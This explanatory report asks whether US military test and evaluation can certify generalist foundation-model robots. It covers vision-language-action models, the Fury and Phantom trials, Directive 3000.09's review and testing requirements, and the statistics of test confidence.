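# Can military test and evaluation certify generalist foundation-model robots?

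## What is a generalist foundation-model robot, and what would certifying one mean?

A generalist robot attempts many different tasks on instruction, including tasks that nobody programmed into it or tested it on separately. Like a chatbot, it runs on a foundation model, a large neural network that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. In robotics this is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Armed forces have begun to try such robots, but their method of approving autonomous systems predates the technology. Testers run a system through a stated set of missions, places and conditions, and officials then allow its use within that set. This method may not produce a sound approval for a robot with no fixed list of tasks.

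Suppose an infantry company has a resupply robot, a waist-high vehicle with four wheels, two arms, a few cameras on a short mast and a radio. A soldier tells it to take two water cans to second platoon and bring back the dead batteries, and it sets off, though nobody programmed it for that task. The next day somebody asks it to drag a branch off the track, and the day after to hold a tarpaulin over a casualty. A year later the army bolts a machine gun to the vehicle but keeps the same model controlling it, and soldiers start giving it orders like "watch that road while we move."

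### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a model as a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible course of action in light of what the robot observes:

π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

At time *t*, I is the set of camera images, ℓ is the instruction, and q is the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint positions. A is a "chunk", a list of the next several actions.

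Suppose the resupply robot has reached the water point. Its cameras each take a picture, and software splits the soldier's order into tokens, the word fragments that language models work on. A vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text from the web, processes the pictures and the order together. It outputs an array of numbers, which a smaller action network takes as input. In many current models, the action network uses diffusion, which means it starts from random noise and refines it over a fixed number of steps into a usable sequence of movements, called a chunk. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) gives typical figures of 5 to 10 refinement steps and 10 to 50 future actions. One action might be "left gripper two centimetres forward, close slightly". *MANGO* (2026), a paper on automated testing of these models, explains that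 the robot's ordinary control system then computes and applies the joint movements that put the gripper there. After finishing the chunk, the robot takes new pictures and repeats the cycle with the same order.

The widely used model π0 repeats this loop about twice a second, so a ten-minute delivery takes about 1,200 calls to the model. In the simplest designs, none of these calls produces a statement of how the robot classified the object in front of it. Most of these models are also what Kadam and Parsa call "effectively Markovian", which means that their next action depends only on the current observation. Unless its makers add a memory, the resupply robot has no record that it has already delivered one of the two cans.

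The breadth comes from training. RT-2, the model that gave the class its name, represents robot actions as text tokens, so a network that could already generate text could learn to generate movements in the same way. It was trained on web data and robot recordings together. Later developers collected far more data. They used about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, recorded while people steered the machines by remote control, and 20,000 hours of video from cameras worn by people for a model called GR00T N1.7. Developers hope that knowledge from the web carries over, so that a robot can pick out a jerrycan even if its own recordings contain none.

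How far it carries over is less clear. When the developers of π0.5 removed parts of the training data to see what each contributed, they found that data from other robots and other places was important for work in unfamiliar homes. The web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings, and Kadam and Parsa report that its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. A study with a UR5 industrial arm, also titled *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), describes the promise of transfer across tasks and machines as only partially fulfilled. If variety of places matters that much, an army has reason to ask which places the data covers, because they probably don't include its next theatre of war.

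*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, includes only systems that generate control commands directly and excludes those in which a model picks from a set of ready-made skills. This distinction matters for testing because a model that generates its movements afresh has no fixed list of skills to work through. If a robot picks from forty skills, a test team can test them one at a time, though it will still have to consider the order in which the robot combines them.

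### The older design, in separate modules

Engineers built earlier autonomous vehicles from distinct components. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this classical arrangement, in which perception, state estimation, planning and control each have an explicit interface and their own responsibility. A resupply robot built this way would have a perception module that turns camera images into a list of obstacles and their positions, an estimator that works out where the vehicle is, a planner that draws a path around the obstacles, and a controller that steers along the path. Each part can have its own specification, and a test team can check each part against it. For example, the perception module might have to report every standing person within 30 metres, and the planner might have to keep the path at least a metre away from anything on the list (these numbers are invented).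 If the vehicle clips a crate, testers can use the logs to tell whether the perception module missed the crate or the planner drew the path too close to it.

A vision-language-action model need not produce an obstacle list. *MANGO* describes images, instruction and body readings as going into one shared representation. Nobody writes a specification for that representation. Testers can still watch what the whole robot does, but they lose the intermediate points where they used to take measurements. The change has reached military products too. Flaherty's *Swarm control* contrasts Scout AI's Fury, which plans missions from plain-language prompts, with autonomy software that engineers wrote by hand as conditional rules.

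The contrast between modular robots and foundation-model robots is one of degree. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026), a recent modular design for flying and ground robots, keeps separate modules for perception, planning and navigation but offers learned policies for navigation, along with safety filters that adjust the path when depth measurements show a hazard. Some makers of vision-language-action models, meanwhile, split them into two levels. An upper model interprets the order and writes out a subtask, such as "pick up the can", and a separately trained lower model turns the subtask into movements. Testers can log and read those subtasks, which is a real gain, but this does not restore the specification, because the upper model is not limited to a fixed list of subtasks.

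Modular design never guaranteed that the whole system would work, because parts that each meet their specifications can still combine badly. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, one attraction of end-to-end learning is that it may capture couplings that engineers find hard to model.

### The testers' vocabulary

Test and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions to collect data, then judging from the data whether the system works well enough. For example, testers might find that a robot completed 46 out of 50 deliveries, and evaluators would then decide whether 46 is enough. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the process as a comparison of the system with its requirements and specifications, so someone has to write the requirements first.

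Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, while validating it means checking that it meets the real need behind the purchase, in the most realistic setting the testers can arrange. The resupply robot might carry 80 kilograms up a 20-degree slope, as its specification requires, and still fail validation because platoons get their water later than they did when a soldier carried it. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently. Their "validation data" are examples that they hold back from training and use to tune the model, so a developer's good validation scores are weak evidence that the robot is useful to a platoon.

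Developmental testing takes place during design, while engineers can still fix faults cheaply. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. Operational testers judge effectiveness (whether units accomplish the mission with the system) and suitability (whether those units can keep it running, maintain it and train on it). For combat systems they also judge survivability and lethality. Programmes traditionally ran the two as separate stages, but the Department of Defense now urges them in its guidebook to overlap the stages.

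Every such test assumes an operating envelope, which is the stated set of missions, places, conditions and opponents for which testers examine a system and officials approve it. Engineers in civil driving call the equivalent the operational design domain. The resupply robot's envelope might cover distances of up to two kilometres on dirt tracks and in open woodland, in daylight, with no snow or enemy jamming. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, directs testers to examine how well users can predict the system's actions across the envelope and when the system leaves it.

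That manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning; the Pentagon intends to extend it once test procedures for them mature. Developers normally build a vision-language-action model from a generative vision-language model, so a test team would first have to decide whether the manual covers the resupply robot.

### A chain of decisions

The US military issues no single certificate for a robot. Approval takes a series of steps, with different people responsible for each. Military rules do use the word "certify" for narrower matters. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 ("the Directive"), the armed services certify that operators of autonomous weapons have had the right training.

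| Step | Who is responsible | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety release | The service's test or safety authority | Whether soldiers may handle the system in a test, and within what limits |
| Test reports | Developmental testers, then an independent operational test agency | How the system performed, and whether it is effective and suitable |
| Law-of-war legal review (weapons only) | Military and Pentagon lawyers | Whether the armed forces could lawfully use the weapon |
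| Senior review (some autonomous weapons) | Three top officials, before formal development and again before fielding | Whether the weapon satisfies the Directive |
| Fielding decision | The official in charge of the acquisition programme, or the service's leaders | Whether units receive the system for operational use |

The unarmed resupply robot goes through a shorter chain, because there is no weapon for the lawyers to review and the Directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. Adding the machine gun triggers the legal review and, with some exceptions, the senior review if the robot can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the Directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon had published none by early December, so outsiders can examine only the 2023 text.

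The legal review is much older than the rules on autonomy. It has been US policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), and the Pentagon's Directive 5000.01 now requires it. Lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target instead of hitting soldiers and civilians alike. States that have ratified the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including the United Kingdom, must conduct a similar review under Article 36. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

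Lawyers ordinarily judge a weapon by its intended use, because a soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully. A rifle's intended use is plain, but to judge the armed resupply robot, lawyers would also need to know how often the model mistakes a man with a shovel for a man with a rifle, and only testers can tell them that. Wood and Hamilton point out that the legal review, the senior review and test and evaluation all draw on the same evidence. A gap in the testing therefore affects every later decision.

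Certifying a robot here means bringing this chain to a justified approval for stated uses. An official can sign on thin evidence, but the approval is then unjustified. Strong evidence also fails to justify an approval if it concerns a different use. Fifty successful deliveries of water along dirt tracks support approving the robot for that task, but they do little to support approving it to move a casualty, which the same robot will attempt if a soldier asks.

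The central difficulty is that testing starts from a system's intended use, and makers sell a generalist robot as having no single one. Testers need missions to write requirements, and requirements to design tests. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Directive repeats, calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. If the army lists the uses narrowly, it approves a small part of what it paid for, and troops will be tempted to use the robot for more. If it writes "logistics support", no affordable set of tests covers everything the phrase allows. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often "too broad or too narrow", and that black-box components leave performance unknown in untested scenarios. Armies can approve a truck without listing every load because it has a driver, whose judgment the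 truck's testers do not have to assess. The resupply robot's model, however, decides how to carry out an order that no tester has given it.

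## Which robots of this kind have armed forces tried?

Soldiers or defence officials have tried products from at least two companies that build robots on foundation models. Scout AI, in California, makes Fury, software that directs vehicles and drones from plain-language orders. Foundation Future Industries, in San Francisco, makes a humanoid robot called Phantom. Both companies were founded in 2024 and have Pentagon contracts, so officials may have to decide about such machines within a few years. So far the public evidence comes mostly from demonstrations.

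A demonstration is a run arranged to show that a system can do a task. The organiser, usually the developer, picks the task and the place and may repeat the attempt until it works. In a test, someone sets the conditions, the number of runs and the definition of failure beforehand, then records every run. Ideally, that person does not work for the developer.

An event's label is a poor guide to whether it was a test or a demonstration. The technology site TechSpot calls Scout AI's best-known event a "closed military test", but the company's own release describes a demo and names no military unit. The headline of Singsit (2026), *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials*, says "validates", but the article reports that the company demonstrated its vehicles' "operational potential", which is a weaker claim.

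| Trial | What ran | Number of runs made public | Who reported on it | Failures made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fury, central California, released February 2026 | A ground vehicle and drones found and destroyed a truck | One filmed mission | Scout AI | None |
| Scout AI's driving model, Fort Hood, April 2026 | Soldiers tried a self-driving vehicle in a field exercise | None | The Army, without results | None |
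| Phantom, Ukraine, from February 2026 | Two humanoids did supply and reconnaissance tasks | None | Foundation, through the press | A list of faults, without rates |

### Fury's mission in California

In February, Scout AI (2026) released a video of Fury running a mission with real machines on open ground. The mission began when someone entered an order into the company's control software. According to TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) planned the mission. Scout AI calls this part of the system the Orchestrator and says it submits the plan to the commander for approval before anything moves.

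The Orchestrator then wrote each machine a task in ordinary language. The vehicle and the drones carried smaller models of around 10 billion parameters each, which turned the tasks into commands for the driving and flight software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones. When one of them identified the truck, the Orchestrator gave the other machines new tasks, and a drone flew into the truck and detonated an explosive charge. The mission ended with an assessment of the damage.

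Accounts of the human role differ. Scout AI describes an operator "in the loop for supervision", while TechSpot reports that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. Both can be true if the commander approved the plan at the start and nobody had to approve the detonation. The human role would affect which approvals an armed version needs.

The layered design could help testers because the plan and the tasks are text. A test team with access to the logs could check whether the Orchestrator misinterpreted the commander's orders or a drone mistook one vehicle for another. But Scout AI also sells Fury as software for machines it has not worked with before. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports, based on company material, that the model can read a new vehicle's technical documentation and work out how to command it. The range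 of machines is therefore as open-ended as the range of tasks, and an army could test Fury with one type of drone and then connect another type, whose manual the model might misread.

Scout AI's release does not give the number of attempts or describe any failures, and it does not mention decoys, bystanders or enemy jamming. The company claims that Fury can work when communications are poor but offers no measurements. TechSpot cites Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, who thinks the United States needs to use this sort of AI to stay competitive. He also notes that it is hard to verify that such models are reliable and secure, when similar civilian models sometimes fail at online shopping. Scout AI estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment.

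### Scout AI's software in Army hands

The Army's own work with Scout AI concerns a narrower job, driving off road. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Army divided about $15.5 million among Scout AI and two competitors, Forterra and Overland AI. Each company was to install its software on the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier, and give prototypes to soldiers for evaluation in May 2026. Scout AI (2025) announced that purchases after the 16-month contract could reach $150 million. By comparison, the company won $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year, according to Pulse 2.0's *Scout AI Raises $100 Million Series A To Develop Foundation Model*.

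Colonel Ken Bernier, the project manager, wanted the programme to show how reliable commercial autonomy was, which is what testers try to find out. Military Embedded Systems reported that Scout AI also had a safety validation partner, Edge Case Research. A partner on the developer's own team can find faults, but it lacks the independence of the military's operational test agencies.

The Army abandoned this plan within months. Breaking Defense's *Army subbing Polaris MRZR unmanned trucks for ISVs* (2026) cites an industry source who blamed possible safety risks and the low value of the contracts. By August 2026 the Army had moved the work to the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle made by Polaris, which had supplied 12. Michael Rose, the chief technology officer of the Army office in charge, said the aim was a "true head-to-head comparison" of the companies' software. Because every company uses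 the same vehicle, testers can attribute differences in results to the software rather than to the suspension or tyres. Scout AI confirmed it was still taking part. The Army has not published any results.

Soldiers had already tried Scout AI's driving model. *The First Team tests autonomous vehicles* (Winston, 2026), a short Army video, shows troops of the 1st Cavalry Division experimenting with the model during a field exercise at Fort Hood, Texas, on 14 April. In a Defense Department video filmed at the same base three days later, *1st Cavalry Division tests self-driving vehicles* (2026), a supply specialist and a company commander from the division describe a self-driving MRZR. The caption does not name the supplier, but the two videos probably show the same trial.

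Although ordinary troops took part in the Fort Hood field exercise, its purpose was closer to developmental testing than operational testing. According to the Army's description, the developer wanted soldiers' feedback to improve the system. This is a sensible way to find faults early, but it does not settle whether the vehicle is good enough, because the Army has not stated a pass mark or the number of runs.

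Scout AI advertises that a commander can give Fury almost any mission in plain words. The Army's programme compares systems only on off-road driving, a single task that testers know how to measure in kilometres covered and interventions by a safety driver. Good results would support buying the software to drive trucks, but would provide very little evidence about whether the Orchestrator can plan an attack.

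### Phantom in Ukraine

Phantom MK-1 is about 1.75 metres tall, weighs 80 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms. It has eight cameras and five-fingered hands, and it uses a large language model to turn instructions into movements. According to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*, Foundation has $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, some of which it inherited by buying another company. The contracts pay for feasibility work, including trials of robots that would break into enemy positions, but do not commit the Pentagon to buying any robots.

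In February 2026 the company sent two of the robots to Ukraine. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, which draws on CNBC reporting, describes a pilot backed by the US government, with Ukrainian officials taking part. The robots did support tasks and fired no weapons. According to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told CNBC that the trial proved the robots could make supply pickups that now put soldiers in danger. The Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi gave its article on the same CNBC report a less favourable headline, *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*.

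Pathak's account needs independent support because Foundation has a record of overstatement. The company told investors that General Motors had committed to invest and had placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied this, and one of Foundation's founders confirmed the denial. The contracts are also politically contentious because President Trump's son Eric is the company's chief strategy adviser.

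Press accounts of the Ukrainian trial leave out the most important number, the share of the work that people did by remote control. The Next Web describes Phantom's control system as a mix of independent operation and supervised teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. If an operator guided the robot to a crate and closed its fingers around the handle, the pickup provides evidence about the legs, the hands and the radio link, but hardly any about the model.

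The failures reported so far fit that worry. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) lists the first version's shortcomings as short battery life, poor protection against damp and dust, and too little strength for heavy loads. The robots also needed tougher joints and a way to get up by themselves after a fall. Foundation used these findings to improve the robot, and the new Phantom MK2 keeps out rain and dust and carries up to 91 kilograms. But all the listed problems concern the robot's body, and none involves misunderstanding an instruction or picking up the wrong object. Perhaps the AI model made few such mistakes, or perhaps people did most of the steering.

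The MK2 also comes with a new control system, Cortex II, which learns physical tasks by watching people do them. Foundation says that 60 demonstrations can be enough for it to learn one operation. If that is true in the field, a unit could teach its robot a new task in an afternoon or two, after testing had ended. An approval would then have to cover the teaching as well as the robot, or it would go out of date whenever somebody taught the robot a new task.

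Pathak told Semafor that Foundation wanted "to validate this year and scale next year". Two robots on supply runs provide little basis for validation in the testers' sense. The company now plans early production of the MK2 at the start of 2027, though InternetUA also reports that it was late paying its staff in October.

Its plans for weapons are less settled. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, summarising a Euronews interview, quotes Pathak as expecting to start testing weapon options "as early as next year". The company's stated policy is that a human makes the final decision on the use of force. But The Next Web reports Pathak as saying that the robots will have to decide entirely by themselves in some situations where time is short.

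Buyers may not wait for better evidence. In September, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said he wanted humanoid-like robots in combat within six months and an assault without infantry by September 2027 (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*).

### Other military robots in the news

Many recent reports of "autonomous" military robots describe machines that may not use foundation models. In a demonstration on 15 October 2026, four vehicles from a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hunted for targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, describe one vehicle climbing a hill using satellite images and stopping when it spotted a possible target. Two others then moved up in support, before a simulated rocket strike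 about 300 yards away. An operator had to approve any engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. Neither report mentions a foundation model. DARPA's deputy programme manager said the team wanted to discover "potential operational value and relevant technical challenges".

The vehicles in Singsit's report, from the British arm of ARX Robotics, took part in a large US Army experiment, again with no mention of a foundation model. China has publicly funded military robotics, but the extent of its trials is unclear. The Next Web mentions a humanoid at an event for military cadets in Nanjing, but describes it as motion-controlled, which suggests that it copied a person's movements. Some videos of a supposed Chinese humanoid army were AI-generated fakes.

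A pilot at Fort Benning, Georgia, looks much more like a conventional test. The Army is evaluating self-driving cars and vans there as possible replacements for the ordinary vehicles that move people and supplies around its bases. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, reports that human drivers spend the first weeks mapping routes that officials have already approved, and that evaluations follow in phases. Officials can plan the test this way because they know where the vehicles will go, but nobody can plan for every task in advance when a robot takes whatever order a platoon gives it.

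### How much one success can prove

The California video does show that Fury's task is possible. A language model can plan a mission for a mixed group of machines, and the machines can carry it out on real ground. Before anyone had done this, it was reasonable to doubt that the parts would work together.

Scout AI's footage leaves the failure rate almost entirely unknown. Suppose a system completes its mission in one attempt out of five, and the developer films ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the developer would probably have a good video even though the system usually fails. Nothing suggests that Scout AI chose its footage this way, but an outsider cannot rule it out without a count of attempts.

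Suppose instead that the filmed mission was the only attempt. A system with a true success rate of 5% would succeed on a single try one time in twenty, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. An officer deciding whether to send soldiers behind the machine needs a much narrower range than 5% to 100%.

More runs would narrow the range, but only for conditions like those tested. Even after many successes in a row against a lone truck, the officer would not know how often a drone picks the wrong vehicle when a farmer's truck is parked beside the target, or when snow covers both.

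## What does Directive 3000.09 require before an autonomous weapon is fielded?

Before US forces field an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review and realistic testing against an opponent who adapts. Senior Pentagon officials must also approve the weapon twice, unless it belongs to one of four exempt categories. The Directive allows them to approve a weapon that selects its own targets with no one monitoring it. It sets no maximum failure rate, so officials must judge what rate is acceptable.

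### Which weapons the rules cover

The Department of Defense's Directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not they are lethal. It does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

A weapon's category depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The nicknames below appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The examples are illustrative.

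| Category | Nickname | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | An operator | A homing missile that a soldier fires at a particular tank |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | The weapon, with an operator able to stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
| Other autonomous | Human out of the loop | The weapon | A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds |

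An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A drone is semi-autonomous if an officer sends it against three tanks she can see on a road. If she sends it to destroy any tank of a given model in the valley, the drone selects the targets and is autonomous, even if its software is the same.

Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people often mix these categories up. A weapon with very simple electronics can be autonomous under the Directive, and one with a large neural network can be semi-autonomous.

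Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships, aircraft or occupied bases against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

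The last three exemptions apply only to weapons aimed at materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. A ship's gun is exempt when it shoots at missiles, but a commander would need the senior officials' approval before letting it select people on a quayside as targets. Exempt weapons still go through testing and legal review. Officials are supposed to record why a weapon is exempt before formal development and again before fielding.

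The Department of Defense issued the first version of the Directive in 2012 with three exemptions. The 2023 version added the one for defending uncrewed vehicles. It also dropped a safeguard that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing their own targets after losing their radio link. Engineers may now design a weapon to do that, but it then has an autonomous mode and loses the first exemption.

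### What testers have to do

Section 3 of the Directive sets testing requirements for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it. A service therefore cannot skip the tests by calling a weapon a rapid prototype.

Testers must find out whether the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If the weapon is a drone that hunts trucks, the soldiers playing the enemy should be free to hang netting over their trucks, park decoys beside them and jam the drone's radio. If the netting fails, they should be free to try something else the next day.

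The tests must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody designed. It can appear when a system operates in a complicated environment or when several machines interact. For example, two drones might each be programmed to keep clear of other aircraft and end up pushing each other off course until both miss the target area. This requirement is hard to meet because testers cannot write a test for a fault they have not imagined. They can vary the conditions widely and study the logs for surprises, but the Directive does not specify a method or how much searching is enough.

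For weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so this check is only as good as the requirements. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data. This lets an army correct a fault within days of finding it, but every correction changes the system that the testers examined.

The rules on retesting after a change rely on two terms from control engineering. An *operating state* is a variable, or a list of variables, that describes the status of the system. A *state transition matrix* describes how the system can move from one state to another. An invented sentry gun with four states might have this matrix:

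| Current state | Can go to Safe | Can go to Search | Can go to Track | Can go to Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | On an operator's command | No | No |
| Search | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Track | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Fire | Yes | No | Yes | – |

The gun cannot fire straight from Search, because it has to track a target first. Suppose the manufacturer adds a fifth state, Coast, in which the gun keeps predicting the path of a target that has gone behind a building. The matrix would grow from 16 cells to 25. Testers would have to examine how the gun behaves in Coast, and especially whether it can go from Coast to Fire and shoot where it only predicts the target to be. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees operational testing across the services, could order a new operational test of the whole gun.

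This scheme suits software with modes that engineers can list, which a vision-language-action model may not have. The 2023 version also leaves more to the testing director's discretion. In 2012, every new state had to go through testing, whereas now it goes through "appropriate and tailored" testing as the director orders. Some discretion is reasonable, since correcting a label on a screen shouldn't require repeating a month of field trials, but the amount of retesting now depends heavily on one office.

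The service that owns the weapon must also keep monitoring it after fielding, because conditions can change even when the software stays the same. If the enemy starts painting ambulances to look like army trucks, the old test results no longer describe the drone's error rate.

### The two senior reviews

Three officials conduct each review. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. A working group with representatives from the legal, testing, AI and military staffs advises the officials.

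Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for a major programme, and after an early design review for a smaller one. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, which the Directive distinguishes from "testing, exercises, or experiments". An army therefore needs the second approval before sending an armed prototype into combat, but not before taking it on a field exercise.

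At the first review there is little evidence about performance, so officials examine the design and the plans. They must verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The design must keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and if the weapon cannot stay within them, it must stop or get further operator input. The officials also check that the design and planned use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. A testing plan and a preliminary legal review must be ready.

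At the second review, the officials must verify that tests assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls and limits and to switch functions off. The legal review must be complete, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way troops use the weapon.

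An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. A modified weapon needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones. The Directive does not define "substantially". Officials can debate each case for a missile that gets new software every few years, but they would have to do so every month for a neural network that its developer retrains monthly.

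In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The Directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The 2012 version barred officials from waiving the legal review, and the 2023 waiver clause omits that bar. But the 2023 clause covers only the senior-review rules, so the testing rules in Section 3 and the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews still apply. A waiver does remove the senior officials' check on whether the testing was adequate.

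In its defence policy law for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it should last, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

### How much confidence is enough?

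In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. In the 2023 version, it replaced "will ensure" with "will provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is more accurate, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will function as anticipated in every battle. It is also easier to satisfy, because the Directive sets no numerical threshold for confidence and someone has to judge what is sufficient.

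Suppose a weapon engages the right target in all 200 of its test runs. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%, and only for conditions like those in the tests. An official might accept 1.5% for a gun that defends a ship in open water but refuse it for a gun at a checkpoint, where a single failure could kill a family in a car. Both decisions would fit the Directive, which ties the standard of testing to "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". That phrase was already in the 2012 version, so the 2023 change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" probably made less practical difference than the new wording suggests.

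Under the Directive's definition of failure, officials should reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest level possible. A weapon that is safe only because it never fires would not meet this standard. The Directive sets no numerical limits, but it anticipates them, since one under secretary oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

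The Directive neither sets a numerical threshold for all weapons nor requires each programme to state its own before testing starts. A single threshold would make little sense, given how different a jammer is from an armed drone, but the Pentagon could require each programme to set one in advance. Without that requirement, officials can look at the results first and then choose a threshold that the weapon meets, and they may be tempted to do so during a war, with a contractor waiting.

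### The human in the loop

Many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe that the Directive requires a human in the loop, meaning that a person selects or approves each target. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human "in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the Directive's policy or definitions, and the document includes a review procedure for weapons that select and engage targets without an operator. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. When the Pentagon published the current version, Michael Horowitz, who then ran the office responsible for it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Directive "does not prohibit the development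 of any particular weapon system".

The directive requires an "appropriate" level of human *judgment*, which can come long before the weapon fires. A commander might study an area, decide that only enemy vehicles are likely to be there, and launch a drone that finds and attacks them an hour later. She has judged where, when and why to use the weapon without ever seeing the target. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and says that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon.

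The official may have meant that a person always decides to use the weapon and answers for the result. The same statement did place responsibility with the operator and the chain of command. But whether a person also approves every target matters a great deal for testing, because that person can catch some of the machine's mistakes before anyone dies. Without that check, the weapon fires on those mistakes, and the tests are the main evidence of how often they will happen.

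### What outsiders know about past reviews

By 2019, seven years after the first version took effect, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review. The exemptions partly explain this, because they cover most of the automatic weapons that armed forces already used, such as ships' defensive guns. Confusion about the process may also have contributed. An interviewee told Breaking Defense in 2023 that under the old version "it wasn't necessarily clear what to do" to start a review, and that the new version put the mechanics in place.

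The Pentagon has said very little since. In September 2023, a spokesperson would not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the Directive.

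Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of approved target types would help an enemy design decoys. But because of it, the public can't tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon, or how many test runs they considered enough to approve one. The law requires the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so some members of Congress should know more than the public.

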